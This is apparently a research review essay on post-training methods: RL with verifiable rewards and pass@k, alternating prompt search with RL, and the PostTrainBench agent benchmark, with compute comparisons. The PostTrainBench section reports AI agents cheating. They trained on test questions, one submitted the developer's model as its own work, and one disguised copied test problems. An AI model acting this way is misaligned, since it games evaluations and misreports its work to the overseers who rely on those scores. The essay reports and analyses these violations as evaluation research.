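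Drawing new answers from the improving model helped. After three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning on the 73 problems, the score on the 300 new problems was 70.1 percent instead of 66.9, which closed about 30 percent of the gap. GRPO draws new answers at every step and also learns from wrong ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Rejection sampling was also at a disadvantage because most of the base model's correct answers were to easy problems. Of the 7,961 answers in the mixed set, only 595 were to hard problems.

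Despite the lead, GRPO did not increase the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. The base model solved 98.0 percent of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7 and 96.7 percent. The base model left only two problems unsolved, so this sample could show an improvement of at most two problems.

### Longer runs and harder problems

Yue and colleagues found that more training widened the base model's lead at 256 attempts per question. Raising the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped the RL model a little, but the base model still overtook it. Loss of variety was only part of the cause. When they raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still trailed the base model.

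Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the decline to ordinary RL training on problems the model already solves some of the time. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is steep at zero and almost flat soon after. For a problem the model never solves, raising p to 0.1 percent raises pass@256 to 23 percent. For a problem it solves in at least an eighth of attempts, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so more training on it can barely raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

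Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of maths problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* identifies more precisely where such losses occur.

That paper (2026) traces them to problems that the base model rarely solves, where RL can settle on a common wrong approach before it samples a right one. If the model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

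A fall in the total number of problems solved can hide gains on individual problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RL, but more problems changed from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model with a 0.3 percent success rate on a problem has a 25 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts in one test and succeeding at least once in the next, with no training in between.

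Their other experiment is harder to explain that way, because training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. GRPO would provide no training signal when every attempt fails, but Chen and colleagues describe a simpler rule that gives wrong attempts a reward of −1, so training can presumably still steer the model away from its usual mistakes. This is the best evidence here that RL can expand the range of problems a model solves without outside help.

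On easy problems, by contrast, the evidence suggests that RL does not take the model beyond what it could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards with greedy decoding. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. But it was already right in 23.5 percent of single attempts at these problems, so they were never far beyond its ability, and the result is weak evidence about hard ones.

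In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that a short RL run mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. Adding a fixed set of vectors to the untrained model's internal activations had nearly the same effect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RL changes the output distribution but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. But when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy scored without regard to format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. A short run can therefore miss later improvements in reasoning.

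### Solutions from a stronger model

Fine-tuning can also add information that the starting model never produced. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It scored well above the base model at every number of attempts they tried.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used far fewer outside solutions. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it could barely solve or not quite solve. They trained it to imitate a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models,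 while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They also failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved. The net gain was 188, and a split of 226 to 38 is too lopsided to be chance. However, the counts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct don't match its scores, which imply that it started with 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 reported.

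The low starting scores are a bigger concern. Qwen3-8B got none of its single attempts at AIME 2025 right and solved only 12.2 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the same model was right in 27 percent of single attempts. Something in the test set-up, such as a short output limit, may have held the starting models back, and some of the gain may come from learning to cope with it. The curriculum experiment also didn't test the teacher's solutions without the curriculum, so it can't show how much each contributed.

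Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, used only supervised fine-tuning. Training a model to imitate expert solutions can damage its other abilities when those solutions are written very differently from its own, so the researchers first had the model rewrite them in its own style. Given the question, the expert solution and a draft, the model cuts the draft at a random point and writes a new ending. An acceptance rule favours endings that the model would be likely to write without seeing the expert solution. Repeating these steps gradually makes the text more like the model's own writing while keeping the expert's information.

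For chemistry, GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions to the 1,800 training problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on 600 new problems rose from 34.3 to 66.0 percent, compared with 61.8 percent after fine-tuning on the original solutions. Its average score on five older tests fell only slightly, from 59.7 to 58.6 percent, whereas fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered it to 52.0 percent.

Karan and colleagues measured pass@k on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and the fine-tuned version stayed ahead at every k. On some problems that the starting model never solved, the fine-tuned model succeeded 53.1 and 67.2 percent of the time. Those rates equal 34/64 and 43/64, so the largest k was probably 64 or a multiple of it. A model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 4.6 percent, so the starting rate may not have been zero, though a rise to 67 percent is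 a large improvement either way. If the curves stop at 64, the starting model might still catch up at larger k, as Zhang and colleagues' base model did after trailing their RL model by 8.6 points at k = 64.

### Which results conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement follows from what entered the training:

| Experiment | Starting model | Test | Largest k | New information | At the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
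| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 7 to 32 billion parameters | maths, programming, images | 128 to 1,024 | rewards only | starting model usually ahead |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME | 256 | rewards only | level |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B-Base | number puzzles | 64 | rewards only | about level |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29 GSM8K problems | 64 | rewards only | starting model solves all |
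| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard maths | 256 | rewards only, on unsolved problems | trained model ahead |
| Cai and colleagues | five models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | AIME, MATH-500 | 256 | 60 to 103 teacher solutions per model | trained model ahead |
| Karan and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | chemistry | probably 64 | GPT-5 solutions to 1,800 problems | trained model ahead |

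The gains from teacher solutions are consistent with Yue and colleagues, who found the same thing with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. These gains rule out the broader claim that fine-tuning only makes answers the model could already produce more likely. Chaudhry's result also differs from earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers worked nearly as well as GRPO, but those studies drew new answers from the improving model at every round, which may explain the difference.

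The main disagreement is about RL without a teacher. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that ordinary RL lowers pass@256 as training continues, but they disagree about whether this is a limit of RL or a result of training on problems the model can already solve. Chen and colleagues saw a gain when they trained on unsolved problems, which supports the second explanation, but the gain comes from one 7-billion-parameter model with extra mathematical pretraining. A stricter test would give the base model several thousand attempts at each newly solved problem, in a domain such as programming where a lucky guess can't pass.

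## Alternating prompt search with training of the weights

GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails, and a better prompt may produce a first success. Training also changes which prompts work best for a model. Both are reasons to combine prompt search with fine-tuning. Soylu, Potts and Khattab made an early attempt in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024). Their method, BetterTogether, optimises the prompts of a multi-step system, fine-tunes the model on the system's own runs, and then optimises the prompts again. They expected the first search to produce more successful runs to train on, and the second to adjust the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

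BetterTogether combined SFT with prompt optimisers that don't read written feedback. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) instead alternated between RL and GEPA throughout training. They call their method Fast-Slow Training (FST), because a prompt can change at once while the weights change slowly.

### One cycle

Each cycle of FST has three steps:

1. Take the training problems for the next six RL updates.
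2. Run GEPA on some or all of these problems with the current weights, starting from the previous cycle's prompts. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, reads the attempts and suggests small edits. Keep the best four or eight prompts.
3. Train the weights for six updates under these prompts. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts.

The next cycle searches for prompts that suit the new weights.

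All eight attempts at a problem form one group, whichever prompt they used, so differences in score between prompts contribute to the training signal. Suppose a group has four attempts, and the two under prompt A succeed while the two under prompt B fail. The mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If training compared attempts only with others under the same prompt, every advantage would be zero.

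On CodeIO, a set of tasks about predicting a program's output, training with two prompts scored 40.65 percent after 500 updates with mixed groups and 39.30 percent with separate groups. RL without prompt search scored 39.65 percent. These differences are small, given that the RL run's score fell by about 1.5 points between updates 500 and 640.

Groups that mix prompts aren't essential either. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, compared attempts only with others under the same prompt, and combining prompt search with RL still did better than RL alone. They trained DeepSeek-v3.1 on old AIME problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, whose problems are at least as hard. RL alone scored 38.8 percent and the combination 45.1 percent. On AIME 2025, RL alone scored 56.3 percent and the combination 60.6 percent, a difference of only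 about one problem in 30.

### Fewer steps and higher plateaus

Tiwari and colleagues compared FST with RL alone on three tasks: CodeIO, a set of maths problems called Polaris, and HoVer-hard, where the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. They started from Qwen3-8B for CodeIO and HoVer-hard. That model already did too well on maths, so for Polaris they took the base version and first fine-tuned it on maths solutions.

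| Task | Prompt search alone (measured) | RL alone (fitted plateau) | FST (fitted plateau) | Reduction in steps to match RL's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 30.2 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 3.0 times |
| Maths | – | 46.4 | 49.2 | 1.4 times |
| HoVer-hard | 10.1 | 17.3 | 25.0 | 3.0 times |

The plateaus are estimated by fitting the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used and extending it beyond the last training step. FST's highest measured score was also above RL's on all three tasks. For CodeIO, the fitted gap of 4.4 points is reasonably close to the measured gap of 5.0 points at about 650 updates, when RL scored 38.1 percent and FST scored 43.1 percent.

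The 7.7-point gap between the fitted plateaus on HoVer-hard is less reliable. RL's best measured score there was 19.7 percent, above its fitted plateau of 17.3, so the curve underestimates what RL can reach. FST scored 21.2 percent when Tiwari and colleagues tested its weights and prompt together, only 1.5 points above RL's best score.

A shorter experiment on the larger Qwen3-32B has the same problem. The fitted plateaus were 19.9 percent for RL and 22.3 for FST, but the best measured scores were 21.0 and 22.3. Tiwari and colleagues kept FST's plateau from falling below its best measured score but let RL's fall below, which exaggerates the gap. FST reached RL's best score after 140 updates, compared with 280 for RL, and this saving doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

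Alternating reduces rollouts by less than it reduces steps, because GEPA needs rollouts too. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, six RL updates use 6 × 32 × 8 = 1,536 rollouts, and the prompt search before them may use another 960. If every search uses its full budget, a threefold reduction in steps becomes a reduction of about 1.8 times in rollouts. On maths, the updates use 3,072 rollouts and the search up to 1,500, so with full-budget searches the 1.4-fold reduction in steps gives no reduction in rollouts.

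Training can reuse some of the attempts from the prompt search, since GEPA has already tried the chosen prompts on some of the same problems. On HoVer-hard, about 17,000 of the first 77,000 training attempts were reused, and accuracy was about the same as without reuse. That would bring the reduction in rollouts there to roughly 2.1-fold. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the extra attempts by ranking prompts on those that RL makes anyway.

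### Do the two gains add up?

To find out where FST's gain came from, Tiwari and colleagues tested the starting weights and the FST-trained weights with both the original prompt and the evolved one. These are the results on HoVer-hard:

| Weights | Original prompt | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| After FST | 11.6 | 21.2 |

Here, optimising the prompt alone adds 8.6 points and training the weights alone adds 9.6. Doing both adds 19.2, close to the 18.2-point sum of the separate gains.

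But these weights had trained under evolved prompts, so training didn't have to add what the prompts already supplied. RL alone raised the score by up to 17.7 points, from 2.0 to 19.7 percent. Adding the 8.1 points from prompt search alone would give 27.8 percent. FST's measured score was 21.2, and its fitted plateau is only 25.0. The gains from separate runs of RL and prompt search therefore overlap, probably because RL teaches the model some habits that a good prompt would also produce.

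The evolved CodeIO prompt shows what those habits might be. The original prompt gave four sentences of general advice, while the evolved one has a long list of warnings against mistakes the model had made, such as inventing a plausible number when a calculation is long, rounding intermediate results, or wrapping the answer in extra formatting. A model can learn to avoid all of these mistakes from rewards alone.

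Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had to alternate:

- **Prompt search before RL.** More searching before training began did not close the gap to FST.
- **Prompt search after RL.** On CodeIO, this raised the RL model's score from 38.1 to 39.3 percent, still well below FST's 43.1. Another search after FST added only 0.2 points.
- **A prompt evolved for the starting model.** When they gave this prompt to the FST-trained model in place of its own, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell from 21.2 to 17.9 percent.

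The last control suggests that a prompt and weights can become adapted to each other. The trained model still did much better with the older prompt than with the original one, which scored 11.6, so most of the older prompt's advice remained useful. Searching less often also seemed to lower the score. On CodeIO, the score after 500 updates was 42.8 percent with six updates between searches and 41.1 percent with twelve, though that difference is close to the normal variation within a run.

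On maths, training the weights accounted for almost the whole gain, from 20.0 to 47.2 percent. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because their specially prepared starting model was worse at following instructions, so a better prompt had less effect.

### Training the weights to do without the prompt

A model trained with FST can depend heavily on its prompt. Without the prompt, it scored 25.1 percent on CodeIO, compared with 38.1 percent for the model trained by RL alone. Anyone who uses the FST model for that task therefore has to keep the prompt as well.

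Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, combined GEPA and GRPO in a way that avoids this. They use GEPA to find prompts that help with problems the model solves in at most one of six attempts. The model attempts these problems with the prompts, but the training update treats its solutions as if it had seen only the problem, so it learns to produce them without the prompts. A filter skips tokens whose probability changes greatly when the prompt is removed. Without this filter, training eventually broke down.

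The P²O paper trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 difficult maths problems and tested it without any special prompt. With equal numbers of rollouts, the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 45.9 percent to 54.9 with GRPO and to 63.0 with P²O. The starting model wrote the prompts for that P²O run. When Kimi-K2, a much larger model, wrote them, the average was only 58.5 percent. The gain from combining the methods therefore doesn't require a stronger model. The FST experiments alone couldn't show this, because GPT-5.2 wrote their prompts.

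Some of P²O's lead may be chance. On another training set, GRPO scored 46.9 percent on AIME 2024 with six attempts per problem but 40.6 percent with eight, and there is no obvious reason why extra attempts should lower the score. But the lead is an average over six benchmarks, which reduces the effect of chance, and P²O also beat GRPO by nearly 5 points on Qwen3-8B.

The reward seems to be necessary too. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model only to imitate its own behaviour under an evolved prompt, without rewarding correct answers. Its score rose above that of prompt search alone but levelled off well below FST's.

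RL needs some successes to learn from, and this is clearest on a puzzle about finding a path through a graph. Twenty-five branches leave the starting point, only one leads to the goal, and the model gets a reward only if the whole path is right. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 such puzzles in 16 attempts at each. RL alone made almost no progress for about 250 to 300 updates, while FST began to earn rewards by about update 50. GEPA by itself solved only a few puzzles, but those gave RL successes to reinforce. GEPA's feedback also showed where each path had gone wrong, which RL's reward did not.

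### When RL overtakes prompt search

RL did much better than prompt search in these experiments, scoring 19.7 percent on HoVer-hard against 10.1. Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite with the same model on their version of HoVer, where prompt search (GEPA) scored 52.3 percent and RL (GRPO) 38.7.

The different RL budgets explain much of the conflict. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts. Tiwari and colleagues used 256 per update for up to 1,500 updates, a total of up to 384,000 rollouts, sixteen times as many. Their runs passed 24,000 rollouts before the hundredth update. By then, RL alone had achieved almost nothing on the graph puzzle, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that it didn't work.

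The training recipes also differed. Tiwari and colleagues followed the improved recipe from Khatri and colleagues, while Agrawal and colleagues used ordinary GRPO and may have updated the weights only 25 times.

The tasks also differed in how much a better prompt could add. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA, a similar task, mainly added a description of the model's job. The original HoVer-hard prompt already states that a first search has taken place and instructs the model to write one follow-up query to find the missing articles. GEPA could still add useful advice, such as using exact Wikipedia titles, but the most valuable information was already there. HoVer-hard is also much harder, with a starting score of about 2 percent compared with 35 in the earlier experiment.

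These differences all favour RL in the newer experiments, so the two sets of results are compatible, but the results can't show how much each difference contributed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that a difference in final scores doesn't show whether one method won because it can produce behaviour the other can't, because it searches more efficiently or because it gets better feedback. It also cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO overall but did worse on some tasks.

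Prompt search probably does better than RL when there are only a few thousand rollouts, and RL probably overtakes it with tens or hundreds of thousands. How many rollouts RL needs to overtake it will depend on the task. RL should need fewer if the original prompt is already good, and more if the model almost never succeeds without a better one.

### Drift, forgetting and learning a second task

Changing the weights can affect more than the task in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues measured how far a model had drifted from its starting point by the KL divergence,

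KL = average of log( p_trained / p_start ),

where the average runs over the tokens that the trained model writes, and the two probabilities are those given to each token by the trained and starting models. A KL of zero means that the two give the same probabilities.

On a set of medical questions, OLMo-3-7B's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.071 after RL and 0.059 after FST. A KL of 0.071 means that the trained model typically gives the tokens it generates about 7 percent more probability than the starting model would. FST also scored higher, with 77.9 percent of the available marks against 74.6 for RL. The difference in drift was larger on some other tasks, where FST reached the same score with up to 70 percent less KL, but there was no difference on maths.

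The medical comparison measured FST's drift without its prompt, which keeps the inputs equal but may miss changes that appear only when the prompt is present. The CodeIO model's rise from 25.1 to 43.1 percent with its prompt restored suggests that such changes can be large.

Less drift did not lead to less forgetting in these experiments. Tiwari and colleagues tested each model on tasks outside its training, with no evolved prompt:

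| Training task | Starting model | RL | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 41.0 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Maths | 26.9 | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| HoVer-hard | 47.5 | 48.4 | 48.5 |

Both methods raised the average every time. An average could hide a loss on one of the tests, but these results don't show that RL damaged the model's other abilities more than FST did. The argument that FST reduces forgetting therefore depends mainly on earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models with a higher KL tend to forget more.

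The clearest drawback of RL appeared when a model had to learn a second task. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on maths with either RL or FST, then gave them 400 updates of ordinary RL on HoVer-hard. The score of the model first trained with RL fell to about zero within 40 updates and stayed there, while the model first trained with FST did nearly as well as one with no earlier training.

This loss of plasticity (the capacity to learn new tasks) depended on the first task. After training on physics, the RL-trained model reached 19.9 percent on HoVer-hard, about as high as RL's best score when starting from the original model, and the FST-trained model reached 24.2 percent. Drift is also a poor explanation for the failure after maths, since RL and FST had drifted about equally on that task. The model's success rate was near zero, which gave GRPO almost no signal, so the model may have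 failed to improve without having lost the capacity to learn.

In another test, a single run spent 200 updates each on HoVer, CodeIO and physics. Every method kept a HoVer score of 44 to 46 percent to the end, so forgetting wasn't the problem. The differences were on CodeIO:

| Method | Final CodeIO score |
|---|---|
| RL | 20.4 |
| RL with 20 percent of each batch from earlier tasks | 19.1 |
| RL with a penalty for drift | 20.2 |
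| RL with one prompt search at the start of each task | 34.2 |
| FST | 40.6 |

Penalising drift didn't help, which is further evidence that drift wasn't what limited RL. A single prompt search recovered most of the difference, so much of FST's advantage came from having a good prompt for the new task. Unlike FST, that search required knowing when the task changed. GEPA's *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a shorter account of the project, adds that FST's initial prompt contained nothing specific to any of the tasks.

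With the three tasks in reverse order, RL stalled on CodeIO again but finished ahead of FST on HoVer, 49.0 to 45.6 percent. On a sequence of six easier puzzles, such as counting letters and rotating a grid of numbers, RL learned every task within 100 updates. FST finished 4.5 points higher on average, mostly because of one puzzle on which it scored 99.9 percent and RL scored 80.

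## What ten hours of fine-tuning on one GPU can buy

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the data and the training method. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) left both to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and search the web. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. It could use any method, as long as it trained only the model it was given, kept the benchmark's test questions out of the training data and did not alter the test program.

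Pairing four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The base models averaged 7.5 percent, and the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released averaged 51.1 percent.

| Benchmark | Base models, standard test | Base models, solved examples in the prompt | After Opus 4.6's training | Developers' own versions |
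|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
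| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Function calling means writing a command for another piece of software, with exactly the right values. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own versions improved least, so AIME counts for 22.7 percent and function calling for 7.5 percent.

Even with that small weight, function calling accounts for 5.5 of the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 added. GPQA accounts for another 3.8, but those points aren't evidence that the models got better at science. The base models scored far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing because they often failed to answer in the required form, and training raised them to about that level.

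The base models also did much better without any training when Rank and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt and dropped the standard test's chat format. Opus 4.6 beat those scores by only 5.1 points. Function calling alone contributes more than that, so across the other six benchmarks, ten hours of fine-tuning did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expect an agent could reach around 30 percent just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

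In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, at HumanEval. It found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test problems, and started supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the training hit a time limit at 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached a score of 28.7 percent, then used the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3 percent. Before training, Gemma had scored zero on a sample of 20 problems. It had probably failed on format there too, since even with solved examples it scored 0.5 percent, against 32.4 percent for the smaller SmolLM3.

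### Beating the developers at one task

On a few tasks, an agent trained a model better than its developers had. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's instruction-tuned version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91 percent, while its developer's version scored 84 percent.

The comparison favours the agents. Google needed a model that could chat, reason, write code and refuse harmful requests in many languages, while the agent only needed one that could write function calls. Rank and colleagues note that such a model is less general, but they did not measure what it had lost. They also count Gemma's 33 percent on GPQA as a win over the official model's 31 percent. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

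A more awkward problem with the 89 percent is that GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind it, sometimes trained on test questions. In twelve runs on function calling, it did so with three of the four base models. The public dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and the agent often failed to notice. Runs caught doing this received the base model's score, so the 89 percent run presumably passed the check, but this agent's results on this benchmark deserve less trust than most. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides cleaner evidence, because it had no violations in any run and its training raised the four models' average function-calling score from 1.5 to 62.8 percent. Ten hours of fine-tuning can therefore produce a large gain, even if the margin over Google is doubtful.

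### Test answers in the training data

Rank and colleagues used another AI agent to read the code from each run and look for forbidden data or models. In a later batch, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had 12 violations in 84 runs, mostly on HumanEval.

Some violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work. In one case Opus 4.6 copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which an honest researcher could do by accident.

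Memorising even a small part of a benchmark can raise a score substantially. If a model can solve 30 percent of a benchmark without memorisation and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of it, it will score 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 47.5 percent. Replacing a flagged run's score with the base model's removes this inflation, but it also removes any legitimate gains from training. An agent's average can therefore be too high if the judge missed violations, or too low because of the scores it replaced.

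### Later agents with the same ten hours

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent on *PostTrainBench*. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1 percent two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2. In the paper's later conference version, the best agent scores 27.9 percent. A November 2026 listing has a top score of 43.8 percent on a revised version with fewer benchmarks. That score can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because dropping a hard benchmark raises the average.

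The scores of 9.9 and 23.2 percent were achieved with the same base models, GPU and time limit, so it was the agent that limited the lower score. A recorded best score is therefore only a lower bound on what the budget allows, as is a plateau under one method.

Several details suggest that the March scores were well short of what ten hours allow:

- Many agents stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three hours.
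- GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 percent when it worked through OpenAI's own command-line program and 7.7 percent through OpenCode, an open-source alternative.
- Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3 percent of tasks.

More time helped some agents more than others. The two agents in this test averaged 10 to 12 percent after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Both were training the same models, so Opus 4.5 levelled off because of how it used the time. Rank and colleagues also tried a twenty-hour limit, but abandoned it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents were told to improve a score, whereas a deliberate attempt to find a model's maximum would also spend effort on ruling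 out better methods.

### The budget compared with pretraining

An H100 can do just under 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second at the precision normally used for training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the whole budget is about

4 × 10¹⁴ × 36,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, and its developers report 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which gives

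6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) = 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 60,000 times the agent's budget. Ten hours is enough to train this model on about 590 million tokens if the GPU does nothing else. The pretraining figure is plausible compared with the European Commission's examples for small models. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. Qwen3-4B is slightly larger than any of them and was trained on an unusually large dataset.

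The ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining varies between models. Google pretrained Gemma-3-4B on about 4 trillion tokens, so the ten hours of fine-tuning that made it better than Google's version at function calling was roughly 1/7,000 of its pretraining.

These ratios leave out work that other people and models had already done. The agents downloaded ready-made exercises, some written by stronger models, and the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ figure excludes the computation used to write them. It also excludes the computation used to run the agent. Running Opus 4.6 as the agent cost $600 to $750 for a set of 28 tasks, or about $25 per task, nearly as much as the $30 GPU rental.

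### How much pretraining a gain is worth

A cheap gain may still be a small one. To put gains from different techniques on one scale, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. Let S(C) be the score of a model pretrained with C operations. If a technique raises a model from S(C₀) to a higher score S*, find the C₁ at which pretraining alone would reach S*. Then

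compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀.

Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 20 points and fine-tuning adds 15. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(15/20), or 5.6 times. If a tenfold increase added only 10 points, the gain would be 10^(15/10), or 32 times. A modest error in the slope can therefore change the result substantially.

Two Qwen models in PostTrainBench, for example, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, were pretrained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 4/1.7 = 2.35 times as much compute. With solved examples in the prompt, they scored 46.7 and 74.4 percent on GSM8K. Fine-tuning that raised the smaller model to 74.4 percent would be a gain of almost 28 points, but its compute-equivalent gain would be only 2.35. On function calling, both models scored zero. The extra pretraining compute didn't raise the score, so no finite factor matches a gain of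 tens of points from fine-tuning. A very high compute-equivalent gain may just mean that the task needs a format that models don't learn in pretraining.

Davidson and colleagues covered techniques such as better prompts, tool use, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

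Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The review ran no experiments of its own and relied on published results, which tend to favour techniques that worked. Each estimate also applies to only one task, so a technique that matches 20 times the pretraining compute on maths may add nothing on translation. The factors can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes, as prompt search and reinforcement learning partly did on HoVer-hard. Choosing among many answers also takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, which a measure based on training compute leaves out. Finally, the models were older. Solved examples helped GPT-4 on medical questions but lowered o1-preview's score, so a gain measured in 2023 may since have disappeared.

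Researchers use the same kind of calculation for algorithmic progress as a whole, which includes better pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives an informed guess that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of all AI progress.

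Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had typically been too high. A forum comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the operation count includes post-training. A reply points out that the statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

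### Rules that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to meet duties such as documenting how the model was trained. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties, including risk assessments. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These rules leave open what happens when someone else fine-tunes the model.

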